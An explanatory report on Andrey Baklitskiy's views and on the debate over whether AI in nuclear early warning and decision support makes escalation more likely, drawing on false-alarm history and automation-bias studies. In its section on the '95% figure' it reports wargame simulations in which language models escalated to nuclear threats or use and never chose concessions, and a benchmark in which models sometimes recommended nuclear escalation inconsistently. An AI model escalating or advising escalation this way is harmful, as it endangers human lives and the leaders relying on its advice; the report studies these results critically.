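# Andrey Baklitskiy and the escalation risks of AI in nuclear command, control and early warning

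## Who Andrey Baklitskiy is and what he has said on record

Andrey Baklitskiy is a nuclear arms control specialist who made his career in Russia and is now a senior researcher at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in Geneva. He works there on nuclear risk reduction, which means practical steps, short of disarmament, that make the use of nuclear weapons less likely. One dispute in that field is whether artificial intelligence that reads sensor data, advises commanders or transmits their orders would make a crisis between nuclear-armed states more likely to escalate.

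### From sensor to launch order

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the people, procedures and equipment through which leaders receive warning, decide and send orders to nuclear forces. Its early warning component consists of the satellites and radars that detect missile launches and the centres that judge whether an attack is under way. Infrared satellites can detect the heat of rocket exhaust within a minute or so of launch. Ground radars detect the missiles some minutes later, once they have climbed above the horizon, and give a better idea of where they are heading. Having both kinds of sensor matters because they fail in different ways. For example, sunlight reflected off high cloud can cause a false detection by an infrared satellite but does not affect radar.

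Duty officers in the warning centre compare the readings and judge how much to trust them. Details differ between countries, but if the officers believe the attack is real, they connect the head of state with senior commanders, who describe the attack and present options that planners prepared long in advance. The leader chooses one and confirms his or her identity with codes. The military then sends a short coded order to missile, submarine and bomber crews, who check that it is genuine before carrying it out.

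A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast can take half that or less. Detection, assessment and the conference call use up part of that time, so a leader who wants to fire before the warheads land may have less than ten minutes to decide. Firing after detecting an attack but before the incoming warheads land is called launch on warning. The alternative is to wait and retaliate with the nuclear weapons that survive the attack, an ability called second-strike capability. A government confident in that capability can wait to find out whether the alarm was false, but one that expects to lose its missiles on the ground feels pressure to fire them early. Two governments under that pressure facing each other lack what strategists call crisis stability, a condition in which neither side in a confrontation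 gains by using nuclear weapons first.

Russian strategists see the appeal of retaliating only after warheads have exploded on Russian soil, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2020). Waiting removes the danger of acting on a mistake, and the retaliation could still annihilate the attacker. They keep to launch on warning because of American missile defences and the prospect of weapons in space, presumably fearing that a depleted force might not get through. Moscow put this posture in writing in June 2020. Its conditions for possible nuclear use included the arrival of "reliable data on a launch of ballistic missiles" attacking Russia or its allies, the Arms Control Association reported in *Russia Releases Nuclear Deterrence Policy*. Russia also keeps Perimeter, or Dead Hand, a Soviet-built system for passing on a retaliatory launch order if an attack destroys the leadership.

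Much then depends on who, or what, decides that the data are reliable. AI could enter the chain at three points. In early warning, a machine-learning system could search satellite and radar data for signs of a launch and combine the data into one picture. AI could also serve as decision support, meaning software that sorts information, assesses threats or proposes options for a human who decides. And it could help transmit orders by routing messages around damaged links or, in the extreme case, by releasing a launch order that no living leader gave. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2024) also included intelligence, surveillance and related conventional systems, and cautioned that technological and logistical obstacles could slow adoption in the nuclear field.

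Governments have come closest to agreement on the final step, the decision to launch. In November 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that AI must never supplant human judgement in authorising or executing a nuclear launch, as the retired US general Shanahan (2025) recalled in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. Their agreement doesn't settle how AI may be used in the earlier steps. A president who keeps the launch decision may still rely on information that software has assembled, and people working with such software are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. So a system with no launch authority could still contribute to inadvertent escalation, in which error, accident or misreading intensifies a conflict without any side intending it. SIPRI (2025) argued that even AI in conventional forces could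 shorten the time for decisions in a crisis and so raise the risk of miscalculation.

### A career between Moscow, Washington and Geneva

Baklitskiy studied Spain and Latin America at university in Yekaterinburg and wrote his thesis on Spanish–British colonial rivalry. A lecturer there, Dmitry Pobedash, got him interested in nuclear issues. He described this in early 2025 to an intern at the PIR Center, a Russian institute that studies nuclear nonproliferation, in Selyavin's *«Без галстука» № 75 с Андреем Баклицким* (the series title means "Without a Tie"). Baklitskiy had also been an intern at the PIR Center, which accepted him on his second attempt, and he rose to direct its programme on Russia and nuclear nonproliferation. Much of his work there concerned a possible agreement on Iran's nuclear programme, which he pursued through unofficial and semi-official talks.

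He then held research posts at the Diplomatic Academy of the Russian Foreign Ministry and at MGIMO, the ministry's university. He also taught courses on nuclear nonproliferation and emerging technologies at both, according to the PIR Center's biography of March 2022. In 2019–2020 he was a visiting fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. When Moscow published its deterrence principles in June 2020, the Russian International Affairs Council (RIAC) asked him and other Russian experts for comment. He belongs to the Deep Cuts Commission, a group of German, Russian and American arms-control experts, according to UNIDIR's profile page *Andrey Baklitskiy*.

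Baklitskiy is one of the few people in the field who have worked in both the Russian and American expert communities, and this shows in his choice to study how each side sees the other. His current job at UNIDIR also gives him reasons for restraint. The institute is funded mainly by voluntary contributions from governments, and he joked to Selyavin that anyone who works in the UN system has 193 bosses. His ideal is an expert who knows from the inside how officials make decisions and then proposes something new, without becoming an official. He said hardly anyone needs recommendations to carry on as before, and admitted that this ideal is easier to state than to live up to.

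### What he says in his own name

The interview is informal and covers his childhood and badminton as well as his profession. His remarks on nuclear matters are therefore short, and he does not defend them against objections, but they are still the clearest statement of how he thinks.

He began professional work on nuclear issues in 2011, the year the New START treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons entered into force. He remembers it as a time of optimism about arms control. He says the world has gone downhill since, and arms control with it. In his view, anyone who studies the history of arms control can see some scenarios repeating, and he is surprised that some people are willing to go through them again when everyone knows how they usually end. He also said that at some stage one realises that most of international security comes down to how particular people behave and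 deal with one another, and that many things then become clearer, especially with some knowledge of sociology and political science.

Baklitskiy told Selyavin that there is no final answer to whether deterrence works or, if it does, how. Fortunately, he said, nobody can run the experiment, which leaves a lot of room for theories and interpretations, and people often choose the ones they like.

The likely reason is that the historical record fits several explanations. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, which could be because deterrence works, because leaders had little wish to attack in the first place, or because the world was lucky several times. Telling these explanations apart would require rerunning history without the weapons. Historians can reconstruct particular crises, and researchers can put officials through war games. Both kinds of study can make one theory look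 better than another, but neither reproduces a leader who believes that real warheads are on the way. Baklitskiy's scepticism is therefore compatible with learning a good deal about deterrence, though he rules out a decisive test.

He is particularly interested in how states and their leaders determine what counts as a risk and where it comes from. He also holds that researchers should describe reality as it is, not as they would like it to be or as other people, even very respected ones, see it.

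Baklitskiy does not discuss AI in the interview, and no statement by him on AI in nuclear forces, automated early warning or Perimeter has been found. His teaching covered emerging technologies, and in January 2026 the young Pugwash network ISYP (2026) thanked him as an adviser to its project on a "third nuclear age", which includes technological change, but neither shows what he thinks about AI in nuclear forces. Three of his documented views are still relevant. If no experiment can show whether deterrence works, then none can show how much a given piece of software would weaken or strengthen it, and confident forecasts in either direction deserve the suspicion he directs at theories people find congenial. If security depends on how particular people behave, a warning algorithm's accuracy is not enough to judge its effect, which also depends on whether an officer trusts or overrules it.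 If leaders act on the risks they perceive, a rival's AI could alarm them whether or not it performs as they imagine. He has not applied these views to AI himself and might not accept these inferences.

### What he has written with others

His co-authored work deals more directly with how escalation happens. In February 2018 he and Olga Oliker, an American specialist on Russian strategy, criticised the Trump administration's Nuclear Posture Review. The review proposed a response to a supposed Russian plan to "de-escalate" a losing war with a limited nuclear strike. In their title, they called that response a dangerous solution to a nonexistent problem. They argued that a state can create a new danger by arming itself against a doctrine its adversary does not hold.

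Two years later, Baklitskiy, Bidgood and Meier (2020) warned in *Russian-U.S. Strategic Stability Talks*, written for the Deep Cuts Commission, that Washington and Moscow would soon have almost no area of military competition under regulation. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies republished the passage as *Russian–US Strategic Stability Talks* (2020). They expected a higher risk of crisis escalation and an unconstrained arms race, but they also thought the collapse of traditional arms control made room for new kinds. One episode in their account has some relevance to AI because a dispute about a newer technology stopped talks about nuclear weapons. In March 2018 Russia cancelled a planned round of strategic talks after the United States, citing alleged Russian cyberattacks, decided against holding consultations on cybersecurity.

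The longest text is Baklitskiy and Opatowski (2024), in *Nuclear Risks*, which UNIDIR released on 23 January 2025. It grew out of a two-day retreat in Montreux in 2023, where 14 senior non-governmental experts, some of them former officials, discussed how China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States perceive nuclear risk. The participants spoke on condition that nobody would attribute remarks to them by name. Most of the report relays their views rather than Baklitskiy's. He told Selyavin that a companion report on the views of non-nuclear states was on its way, but UNIDIR's list *Nuclear weapons risk reduction* did not include one by late April 2026.

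Baklitskiy and Opatowski express their own views most clearly in the passages that frame the discussion. They write that other factors matter too, but that these ultimately pass through the "subjective perceptions of the State's leadership", a point Baklitskiy also made in the interview. They add that nobody will ever know the full spectrum of nuclear risks, partly because states cultivate ambiguity and secrecy, and partly because complex systems can always behave unexpectedly.

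The experts' perceptions differed widely. Russno experts described a fear of a massive disarming strike, using both nuclear and conventional weapons, that would leave Russia unable to retaliate. According to the report, such a fear could push a state towards launch on warning. American experts worried more about limited strikes, which an adversary might launch to calm a conflict but which could widen it. Officials in the two capitals would therefore bring quite different expectations to an ambiguous warning signal. Some participants doubted that the Russian fear was realistic, because current surveillance could not miss the large preparations a disarming strike would require. Others proposed exchanging data to ease the fear.

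Chinese experts once believed that the United States had a conventional intercontinental missile programme and planned to put nuclear warheads on its hypersonic weapons. Both beliefs were mistaken, and both suggested a possible first strike. This is the report's best evidence that perception matters, because the alarm did not depend on any real capability. However, it is only one example, and participants recalled it after the fact.

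Much of the discussion is about inadvertent escalation, which one participant called a defining risk scenario for many diplomatic efforts. The reasons given are partly political. The nuclear powers are comfortable with the idea because they can work on it through hotlines, notifications and military contacts, without giving up weapons or the ambiguity of their doctrines. Participants also reported a newer, growing fear of deliberate nuclear use. If they are right, research focused on accidents and false signals, where most worries about AI belong, covers only part of the danger.

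Baklitskiy and Opatowski mention AI only twice, briefly. They first list it with cyber capabilities among the new technologies that blur the line between nuclear and non-nuclear forces, a problem that calls for involving states without nuclear weapons, especially allies of the nuclear powers. Later they relay a suggestion that the five powers could build on the concept of responsible use of AI. They don't explain in either passage how AI would cause or prevent escalation. The participants were unsure whether the five should take up emerging technology at all, and some wondered whether it was too ambitious and untimely. American experts added that talks on such technologies tend to produce norms, which rivals routinely break, rather than limits that inspectors can verify, as older arms control did. Some experts thought the five might manage a narrower step, jointly recognizing that a president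 or prime minister must be the top authority in nuclear decisions.

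## The case that AI makes nuclear escalation more likely

Most arguments that AI raises the risk of escalation concern the conditions in which a leader decides, and few involve a machine firing missiles by itself. A leader could have less time to decide, act on a false warning that no officer questioned, or strike early for fear of what a rival's software can do.

### The minutes between launch and impact

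A land-based missile takes about half an hour to reach its target, but a leader can spend only part of that time deciding whether to launch in response. A submarine-launched missile can arrive in 10 to 15 minutes, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2015). The launch procedure for American land-based missiles takes about two minutes, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, but the missiles remain vulnerable to nearby nuclear explosions while they climb. A 1975 RAND report published by the National Security Archive (2019) put the time from the president's decision to high altitude at about seven minutes. To get these missiles clear before an incoming missile lands, the president must therefore decide by about minute 23 if its flight takes 30 minutes, or by about minute 5 if it takes 12.

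The table shows both cases. The split between assessing the warning and deciding what to do is illustrative, because the actual split depends on how clear the warning is and how quickly officers can reach the president.

| Step | Land-based missile, 30-minute flight | Submarine-launched missile, 12-minute flight |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the exhaust | minute 1 | minute 1 |
| Officers assess the warning and reach the president | minutes 1–13 | minutes 1–4 |
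| President hears the options and decides | minutes 13–23 | minutes 4–5 |
| Crews launch and the missiles climb clear | minutes 23–30 | minutes 5–12 |
| Warheads land | minute 30 | minute 12 |

Ten minutes is a generous estimate of the time the president would have to decide. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) reports that analysts estimate less than ten, and Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two or three at best. Russian leaders may have even less time. Postol (2022) estimated that their radars would give them seven or eight minutes' warning of a submarine-launched missile, a third to a quarter of what American leaders get. If Russian missiles take as long as American ones to get clear, Russian leaders would have almost no time for judgement.

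All this applies only to a leader who insists on firing before impact. Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) point out in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* that a president can always wait and gather more information, though they add that waiting may sometimes leave the country worse off. The Heritage Foundation's *Our ICBMs Are Not On “Hair Trigger” Alert* denies that the United States relies on launch on warning.

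AI would affect decision time during the hours or days of conventional fighting before anyone launches a nuclear weapon, since it doesn't change how fast a missile flies. SIPRI's June 2025 warning about AI in conventional forces therefore applies even if no AI ever enters NC3. Conventional forces are already speeding up. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, describe how Maven, an American targeting system, let twenty people in an Army corps match a cell that had needed more than two thousand during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war against Iran, they write, Maven reportedly gave senior commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days.

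A force that fast, fighting a nuclear-armed opponent, might destroy in one night the radars, airfields and command posts that would once have taken a week to destroy. Some of these would probably serve nuclear forces too, because militaries often use the same equipment for conventional and nuclear operations. American early-warning satellites, for example, are designed to detect both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks, and Russia's Iskander launcher can fire missiles with either kind of warhead. The opponent's leaders would have one night to judge whether their losses were a by-product of the conventional war or the start of a disarming strike.

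According to SIPRI, Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian strategic bomber bases and an early-warning radar, and Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine names drones among the aerospace attacks that could justify nuclear use. Russia has not responded with nuclear weapons, so damage of this kind does not automatically lead to escalation. But this is only a partial precedent, because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and Moscow had no reason to expect a Ukrainian nuclear strike to follow. Moscow would have had more reason to worry if the drones had been American.

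### False alarms and the shortage of real attacks

Warning systems have several times reported attacks that were not happening, and each time people found the mistake before anyone fired. The best-known case occurred in the Soviet Union in September 1983. Scharre (2018) recalls in *Army of None* that on 1 September Soviet forces shot down a South Korean airliner with 269 people aboard, including an American congressman, and that Moscow feared retaliation. Just after midnight on 26 September, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow that received data from Oko, a new network of early-warning satellites. The system reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more, and gave the warning its highest reliability rating.

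Petrov had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He expected an American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, so an attack with only five made no sense to him. He also did not fully trust the network, which was new. The specialists watching the satellite's images could not see a missile, and it was too early for ground radars to detect one. He reported a false alarm, though he later said he had thought the odds were about even. The radars never detected any missiles. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the alarm.

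The American alarms had more mundane causes. On 9 November 1979 a training scenario got into the live computers at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado, and the screens showed a massive Soviet attack. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip produced fluctuating counts of incoming missiles, and bomber crews started their engines. In both cases officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no sign of an attack. On 25 January 1995 Russian radar crews detected a Norwegian research rocket that looked like a missile from an American submarine. Norway had given notice of the launch, but it had not reached the crews. President Boris Yeltsin activated his nuclear briefcase and waited until it was clear that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

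The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) noted that false alarms are more common early in the life of a new warning system, and an AI system would be new. Developers also train machine-learning detectors on large numbers of labelled examples, and there are no examples of a nuclear missile attack. They would have to rely on test launches, space launches and simulations. Test launches usually involve one missile from a known site, whereas a real attack could come in almost any pattern, with jamming and decoys. The known false alarms are few, and each had a different cause. A system trained on the 1983 false alarm, which was caused by sunlit clouds, would have been no better prepared for the Norwegian rocket. Governments may also have kept other close calls secret. Zatsepina (2025) warns in *Waltzing into uncertainty* that AI could therefore give biased advice without its users knowing that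 the data had gaps.

The same shortage also limits testing. To be 95% confident that a detector misses fewer than one attack in a thousand, testers would have to watch it catch about 3,000 attacks without a miss. They can simulate that many, but the result applies to real attacks only to the extent that the simulation resembles them.

Even a very accurate detector would produce mostly false alarms in peacetime, because real attacks are so rare. The numbers that follow are illustrative. Suppose a detector catches 99.9% of attacks and gives a false alarm in 1 of every 10,000 checks when there is no attack. If p is the chance, before the alarm, that an attack is under way, then the chance that an alarm is right is

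0.999 × p / (0.999 × p + 0.0001 × (1 − p)).

In quiet times p might be 1 in a million. In a billion checks, the detector would then catch 999 of 1,000 real attacks and raise about 100,000 false alarms, so an alarm would be right about 1% of the time. In a severe crisis p might be 1 in 1,000. In a million checks, the detector would again catch 999 of 1,000 real attacks but raise only about 100 false alarms, so an alarm would be right about 91% of the time.

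The detector is equally accurate in both cases, but its alarm is far more believable in the crisis because the people reading it already think an attack is more likely. That reasoning is sound if the crisis really has made an attack a thousand times more likely. If the leaders are only frightened, and the true chance is still 1 in a million, they will be 91% sure of an alarm that is 99% likely to be false. A crisis could also make the detector less accurate, since there would be more missiles, aircraft and jamming to confuse it. If false alarms rose to 1 in 1,000 checks, an alarm in the crisis would be right only half the time, but officers relying on the peacetime false-alarm rate would still put the chance of a real attack at 91%.

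A second sensor that fails for unrelated reasons makes alarms much more reliable. With the same error rates, an alarm from both sensors would be right about 99% of the time even when p is 1 in a million. AI could weaken this protection. If software combines satellite and radar data into a single picture, an error in one stream may affect how the software processes the other, and the officer sees one confident answer instead of two independent ones.

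### Whether officers would question the machine

Petrov doubted a system that was new and had known faults, but a system that had been right for years would be harder to doubt. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how readily people defer to AI in a military task. They recruited about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to judge whether it belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds for each one. In most of these rounds, they then received advice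 from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer on the AI's advice about 20% of the time. The figure peaked at 25% among people with moderate knowledge and experience and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that more knowledge corrects this. But these figures include changes from wrong answers to right ones, so they measure reliance on AI more directly than they measure automation bias.

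The follow-up by Kahn and colleagues is more relevant to automation bias and to soldiers. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the original sample who were of similar age and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, the civilians switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. In trials where the advice was wrong, the rates were about 18% and 8% after adjusting for other differences. Training may explain the gap, but the study can't show that it does, partly because the civilians took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI had become much more familiar.

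Real air-defence crews have done worse than the cadets. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, drew on more than 35 years' experience with the Patriot missile system, much of it as an Army psychologist. In its automatic mode, Patriot fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18 in two of the system's 11 engagements.

Commanders had already tried to fix the problem before the second case. After the loss of the Tornado, they put launchers on standby so that someone would take a second look before the system fired. Then electromagnetic interference created a false missile track. An officer ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them, but the units were still in automatic mode and a launcher fired. There was no missile where the track had been, and the interceptor hit the F-18. The officer made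 the decision that led to the launch, but either did not know what the order would do or forgot under pressure.

Hawley found that the Army had trusted the system naively and had not prepared crews to supervise it. With an inadequately trained crew, he wrote, such a system is "a de facto fully automated system". The general who asked for the investigation wanted to know how to keep people vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Officers in a nuclear warning centre must stay vigilant in the same way, though most will never experience the minute of panic in their careers.

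The civilians' error rate is a poor guide to that of nuclear officers. The civilians had no training, colleagues or second sensor, and nothing was at stake. Half the advice they received was wrong, whereas a warning officer would probably work with software that is nearly always right, which may encourage more deference. Horowitz and Kahn defended using the public by arguing that identifying aircraft is a job for junior personnel, but the cadets' results suggest that military samples behave differently.

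Patriot crews are a better comparison, because they had real weapons, bad data and very little time. But they were at war and expecting missiles, and their system could fire by default, whereas a nuclear warning has to pass through several people and a head of state before anyone fires. The Patriot record is good evidence that trained people can fail to supervise a machine as their superiors assume they will, but it can't be used to estimate how often a nuclear warning officer would fail.

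### Fear of a rival's AI

A leader could also feel pressure to act early without any alarm. Nuclear-armed states protect their second-strike capability largely by hiding it in submarines and on mobile launchers. SIPRI argues that AI could make these forces easier to find and destroy by improving surveillance and the guidance of conventional weapons. That would add to the pressure on a leader to fire before losing them, and a government that believed it could find its rival's forces might be more willing to attack them.

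The pressure depends heavily on how good the search is. Suppose a state has 20 mobile launchers, and its rival has the same independent chance of finding and destroying each one. If that chance is 80%, the state has about a 1% risk of losing all 20. At 90% the risk is 12%, and at 98% it is 67%. A modest improvement in software could therefore turn a secure deterrent into a very insecure one. The rival would keep the improvement secret, and inspectors could not count it as they count missile silos. Officials who can't tell whether the figure is 80% or 98% may plan for 98%. Baklitskiy and Opatowski describe Chinese experts alarmed by an American missile programme that did not exist, which suggests that such fears need little basis in fact.

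The danger varies by state. SIPRI expects large and varied arsenals to remain relatively secure in the near term, while smaller forces such as India's, Pakistan's and North Korea's may become more vulnerable. It also thinks worry about advanced American conventional weapons is probably one reason for China's nuclear build-up. China's response suggests that a state with years to react will build more weapons. The case for early use is strongest when a state begins to fear for its arsenal during a crisis and has no time to build more.

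Zatsepina worries about a different kind of misreading, in which two governments understand deterrence differently and build their software accordingly. In English, deterrence mainly means threatening a response to stop an adversary from acting. The Russian term, *strategicheskoe sderzhivanie*, is closer to "strategic restraining". It covers military and non-military measures, in peace and war, and can include acting first to hold an opponent back. Russian policy is also to keep opponents uncertain about the scale, time and place of retaliation, while Western governments tend to prefer transparency.

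If Moscow moved nuclear-capable missiles towards a conflict to discourage NATO from joining it, Western software that treats such movements as preparation for a strike would report a growing threat. NATO might then put its own forces on alert, and Russian software could classify the alert as the aggression that Moscow had been trying to prevent. This could happen with both systems working as designed. According to SIPRI, predictive software does well with physical processes, such as where a missile will land, but is much worse at inferring intentions from actions, which is a reason to expect such mistakes.

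Zatsepina's argument is conceptual and rests on doctrine, official statements and other scholars' work. Zatsepina makes no claim about how Russia uses AI in nuclear decisions, but there is some evidence of Russian interest. In 2021 experts at a Russian Defence Ministry research centre called for AI to analyse the political and military situation to support decisions on using strategic nuclear forces, with officials keeping the final say.

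People also misread each other's doctrines without software, as Baklitskiy and Oliker argued that Washington had done in 2018. Software could make the mistake harder to catch. A commander can ask an analyst why a missile movement looks like preparation for an attack, and the analyst may realise that there is another explanation. If the same assumption is built into a model whose reasoning nobody can follow, the commander may not know to question it, and in a crisis would have only minutes to discover it.

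## The case that the danger is limited or that AI could reduce it

P. W. Singer, an American writer on war and technology, argues that no government will let AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In his essay *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), for the online magazine AI Frontiers, he adds that worrying about this possibility distracts from likelier dangers. However, he thinks AI is already making nuclear war more likely in other ways. In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025), written for the London policy institute Chatham House, Marion Messmer argues that AI in early warning could help prevent nuclear war, provided governments understand its risks better. Messmer still wants all nuclear-armed states to keep AI out of launch decisions.

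### Why leaders would keep the decision

Some of Singer's reasons are technical. An AI trusted with nuclear decisions would have to withstand an enemy feeding it false data, which engineers have found very hard to do, and its developers would have no nuclear wars to train it on. He puts more weight on politics, because technology and laws can change. Leaders have great confidence in their own judgement and would not hand an AI the most important decision of their lives. An elected leader who proposed doing so would face a public outcry, and an authoritarian one has even less reason to share power. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who is also the Communist Party's general secretary, can order a launch.

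He also sees little military demand. Armed forces want AI for repeatedly finding and striking moving targets, as in the 2026 war against Iran, when American forces hit more than 10,000 targets in four weeks, but they mostly aim nuclear weapons at large targets chosen long in advance. Singer cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. Published requests are weak evidence about such a secret subject, though, and American commanders are plainly interested in AI. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, called AI "now integral" to its mission, referring to analysing data rather than launching missiles. The quotation comes from *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, a speech by the director of the Arms Control Association (Kimball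 2026).

Singer worries about an arms race in which governments believe that second place means total defeat. He notes that China deters the United States with about 600 warheads against 3,700, but that no leader would accept having 16% of a rival's AI capability. That capability is hard to measure, so it is easy to exaggerate. He also fears manoeuvring hypersonic missiles, which he says use AI-enabled guidance and could cut a leader's decision time from 15–30 minutes to under ten. That overstates the change, since submarine-launched missiles already leave leaders very little time, and infrared satellites can still detect the rocket that launches a hypersonic glider.

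### The 95% figure

Singer's main example of misdirected attention is a King's College London study. Newspapers reported in February 2026 that AI models resorted to nuclear weapons 95% of the time in its simulated crises.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. They played 21 games, totalling 329 turns, across seven scenarios that ranged from a test of alliance loyalty to fear of an imminent first strike. Each model played each of the others six times and itself once. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 available actions ran from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne ranked them on a scale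 hidden from the models and counted a single tactical strike, or anything above it, as tactical nuclear use.

At least one side reached that level in 20 of the 21 games (95%). The category includes two actions that are only threats, such as targeting major cities and demanding surrender, so reaching it did not always mean that a weapon had exploded. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, and a model deliberately chose it only once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose something less extreme and the simulation's accident rule escalated it to all-out war. That rule gave any nuclear-level action a 5–15% chance of turning into one up to three steps higher.

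The 95% is also a rate per game, and each game gave the models many chances to go nuclear, so it does not show that they nearly always chose to. The average game lasted about 16 turns, so the two sides made about 31 choices in total. If each choice had an independent 9% chance of reaching the nuclear level, 1 − 0.91³¹, or about 95%, of games would reach it at least once. The real choices were not independent, so 9% is not an estimate of how often the models went nuclear.

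The rules rewarded escalation as well. The side that took the more aggressive action gained territory, and threats to destroy cities counted in full only after either side had crossed the nuclear threshold. In the first-strike scenario, Payne told the models that success required "decisive nuclear action". No humans played the same games, so the study can't show that AI is more likely than humans to start a nuclear war, although a *New York Post* headline drew that comparison and Singer called it accurate.

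Other results are harder to dismiss. Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, and no model chose one, even when it was losing. GPT-5.2 reached the nuclear level in only one of its six games without a deadline, but in all eight of its games with a deadline. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effects, and that 21 games are too few for firm statistics. Newer models have since replaced all three models he tested.

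Singer accepts the simulations' results but objects to their premise. He says they matter only if a leader has already handed the decision to a machine or asks one for advice while weighing a strike, and he thinks both are very unlikely. Payne agrees on the first point, writing that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. Singer is less convincing about advice. A president who would never consult a chatbot might still read, perhaps unknowingly, a summary or list of options that a staff officer had drafted with one.

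Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested eight models in that advisory role. Each model had to recommend one of five actions to a real, named nuclear-armed state in each of 76 crisis scenarios. Depending on the model, 8% to 23% of answers recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Nearly all of these were threats, and no model recommended nuclear use in more than 1.9% of its answers. The researchers asked each model every question five times, changing only the order of the options, and all five answers agreed for just 43% of the escalation questions. An official who asked only once would not know that asking again might produce different advice.

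Neither study tested how people respond to a model's advice, so neither shows how often bad advice would change a decision. To find out, researchers would have to take officials through the same crisis with and without a model's advice, including advice that was wrong. The two studies do show that a model can appear cautious in one test and recommend escalation when the deadline or country changes, or even when the same test is repeated. Approving such a model for staff work because it appeared cautious in a few trials is therefore a large risk.

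### How AI could buy time

Messmer starts with early warning, where AI might give leaders longer to decide and to calm a crisis because it can recognise patterns faster than people and analyse more data. Hays (2026) makes a similar argument as part of the case for modernising American NC3 in *On the Precipice*, a report for the Federation of American Scientists. He points out that by the 1970s American satellites were already using automated recognition to pick out missile exhaust from the background. Better software could combine satellite, radar and intelligence data and discard signals caused by space debris or reflected sunlight, so that the president could confer for longer and with more people.

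In the previous section's illustrative timeline, officers took 12 minutes to assess an attack by land-based missiles and reach the president, who then had 10 minutes to decide. If software halved those 12 minutes, the president would have 16 minutes to decide. For a submarine-launched missile, the same improvement would give the president two and a half minutes instead of one. But software can't make a missile rise above the radar horizon any sooner, and an alarm raised before then would rest on less evidence, even though it would give the president more time.

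Better filtering might have prevented some of the known false alarms. Software that tracked the position of the sun and the clouds could perhaps have identified the reflections that triggered the Soviet satellite warning in 1983. In 1995, software with access to Norway's launch notice could have matched it to the rocket that alarmed Russian radar crews. The American false alarm of 1979 is a harder case. Lin (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that an AI assessing all the warning data would almost certainly have mistaken the training scenario for an attack, because a realistic exercise supplies the same data as an attack. Finding the error required looking beyond those data. Software connected directly to the radars and satellites might have shown that they were detecting nothing, but software connected to the computer running the exercise would have reported the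 same false attack as the screens.

Both advocates attach conditions. Messmer warns that a system trained on other kinds of crisis could misread a nuclear one, and that operators may have neither the time nor the information to challenge it. Hays wants resilience to take priority over speed, and he wants independent auditors to test the software. He ranks launch-on-warning decisions driven by opaque models among the uses that could end in catastrophe. He ranks routine equipment monitoring and maintenance scheduling among the safest.

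Lin ranks the uses of AI in much the same way. He considers a use less risky when mistakes do little harm, people have time to review the output and can check it against known facts, and the rest of the system can work without the AI. Predictive maintenance meets all of these conditions, while judging within a few minutes whether an attack is under way meets few of them. The uses that would give a president more time are therefore mostly among the riskier ones, and Messmer's case depends on a standard of testing that would be very hard to reach with so few real examples.

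### What governments have promised

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. The exceptions are Israel and North Korea. Kimball quotes the main statements, which differ in scope.

| Date | Who made the statement | What humans are to control |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | France, the United Kingdom and the United States, in a joint working paper | "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
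| November 2024 | Joe Biden and Xi Jinping | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| December 2025 | UN General Assembly, in resolution 80/23 | Any NC3 system that includes AI, which must not start a decision on nuclear use by itself |
| May 2026 | Russia, in a report to a treaty conference | Nuclear weapons generally, with human judgement playing "a decisive role" |
| 2026 | United States, in a report to the same conference | Informing and carrying out the president's decisions to begin or end nuclear use |

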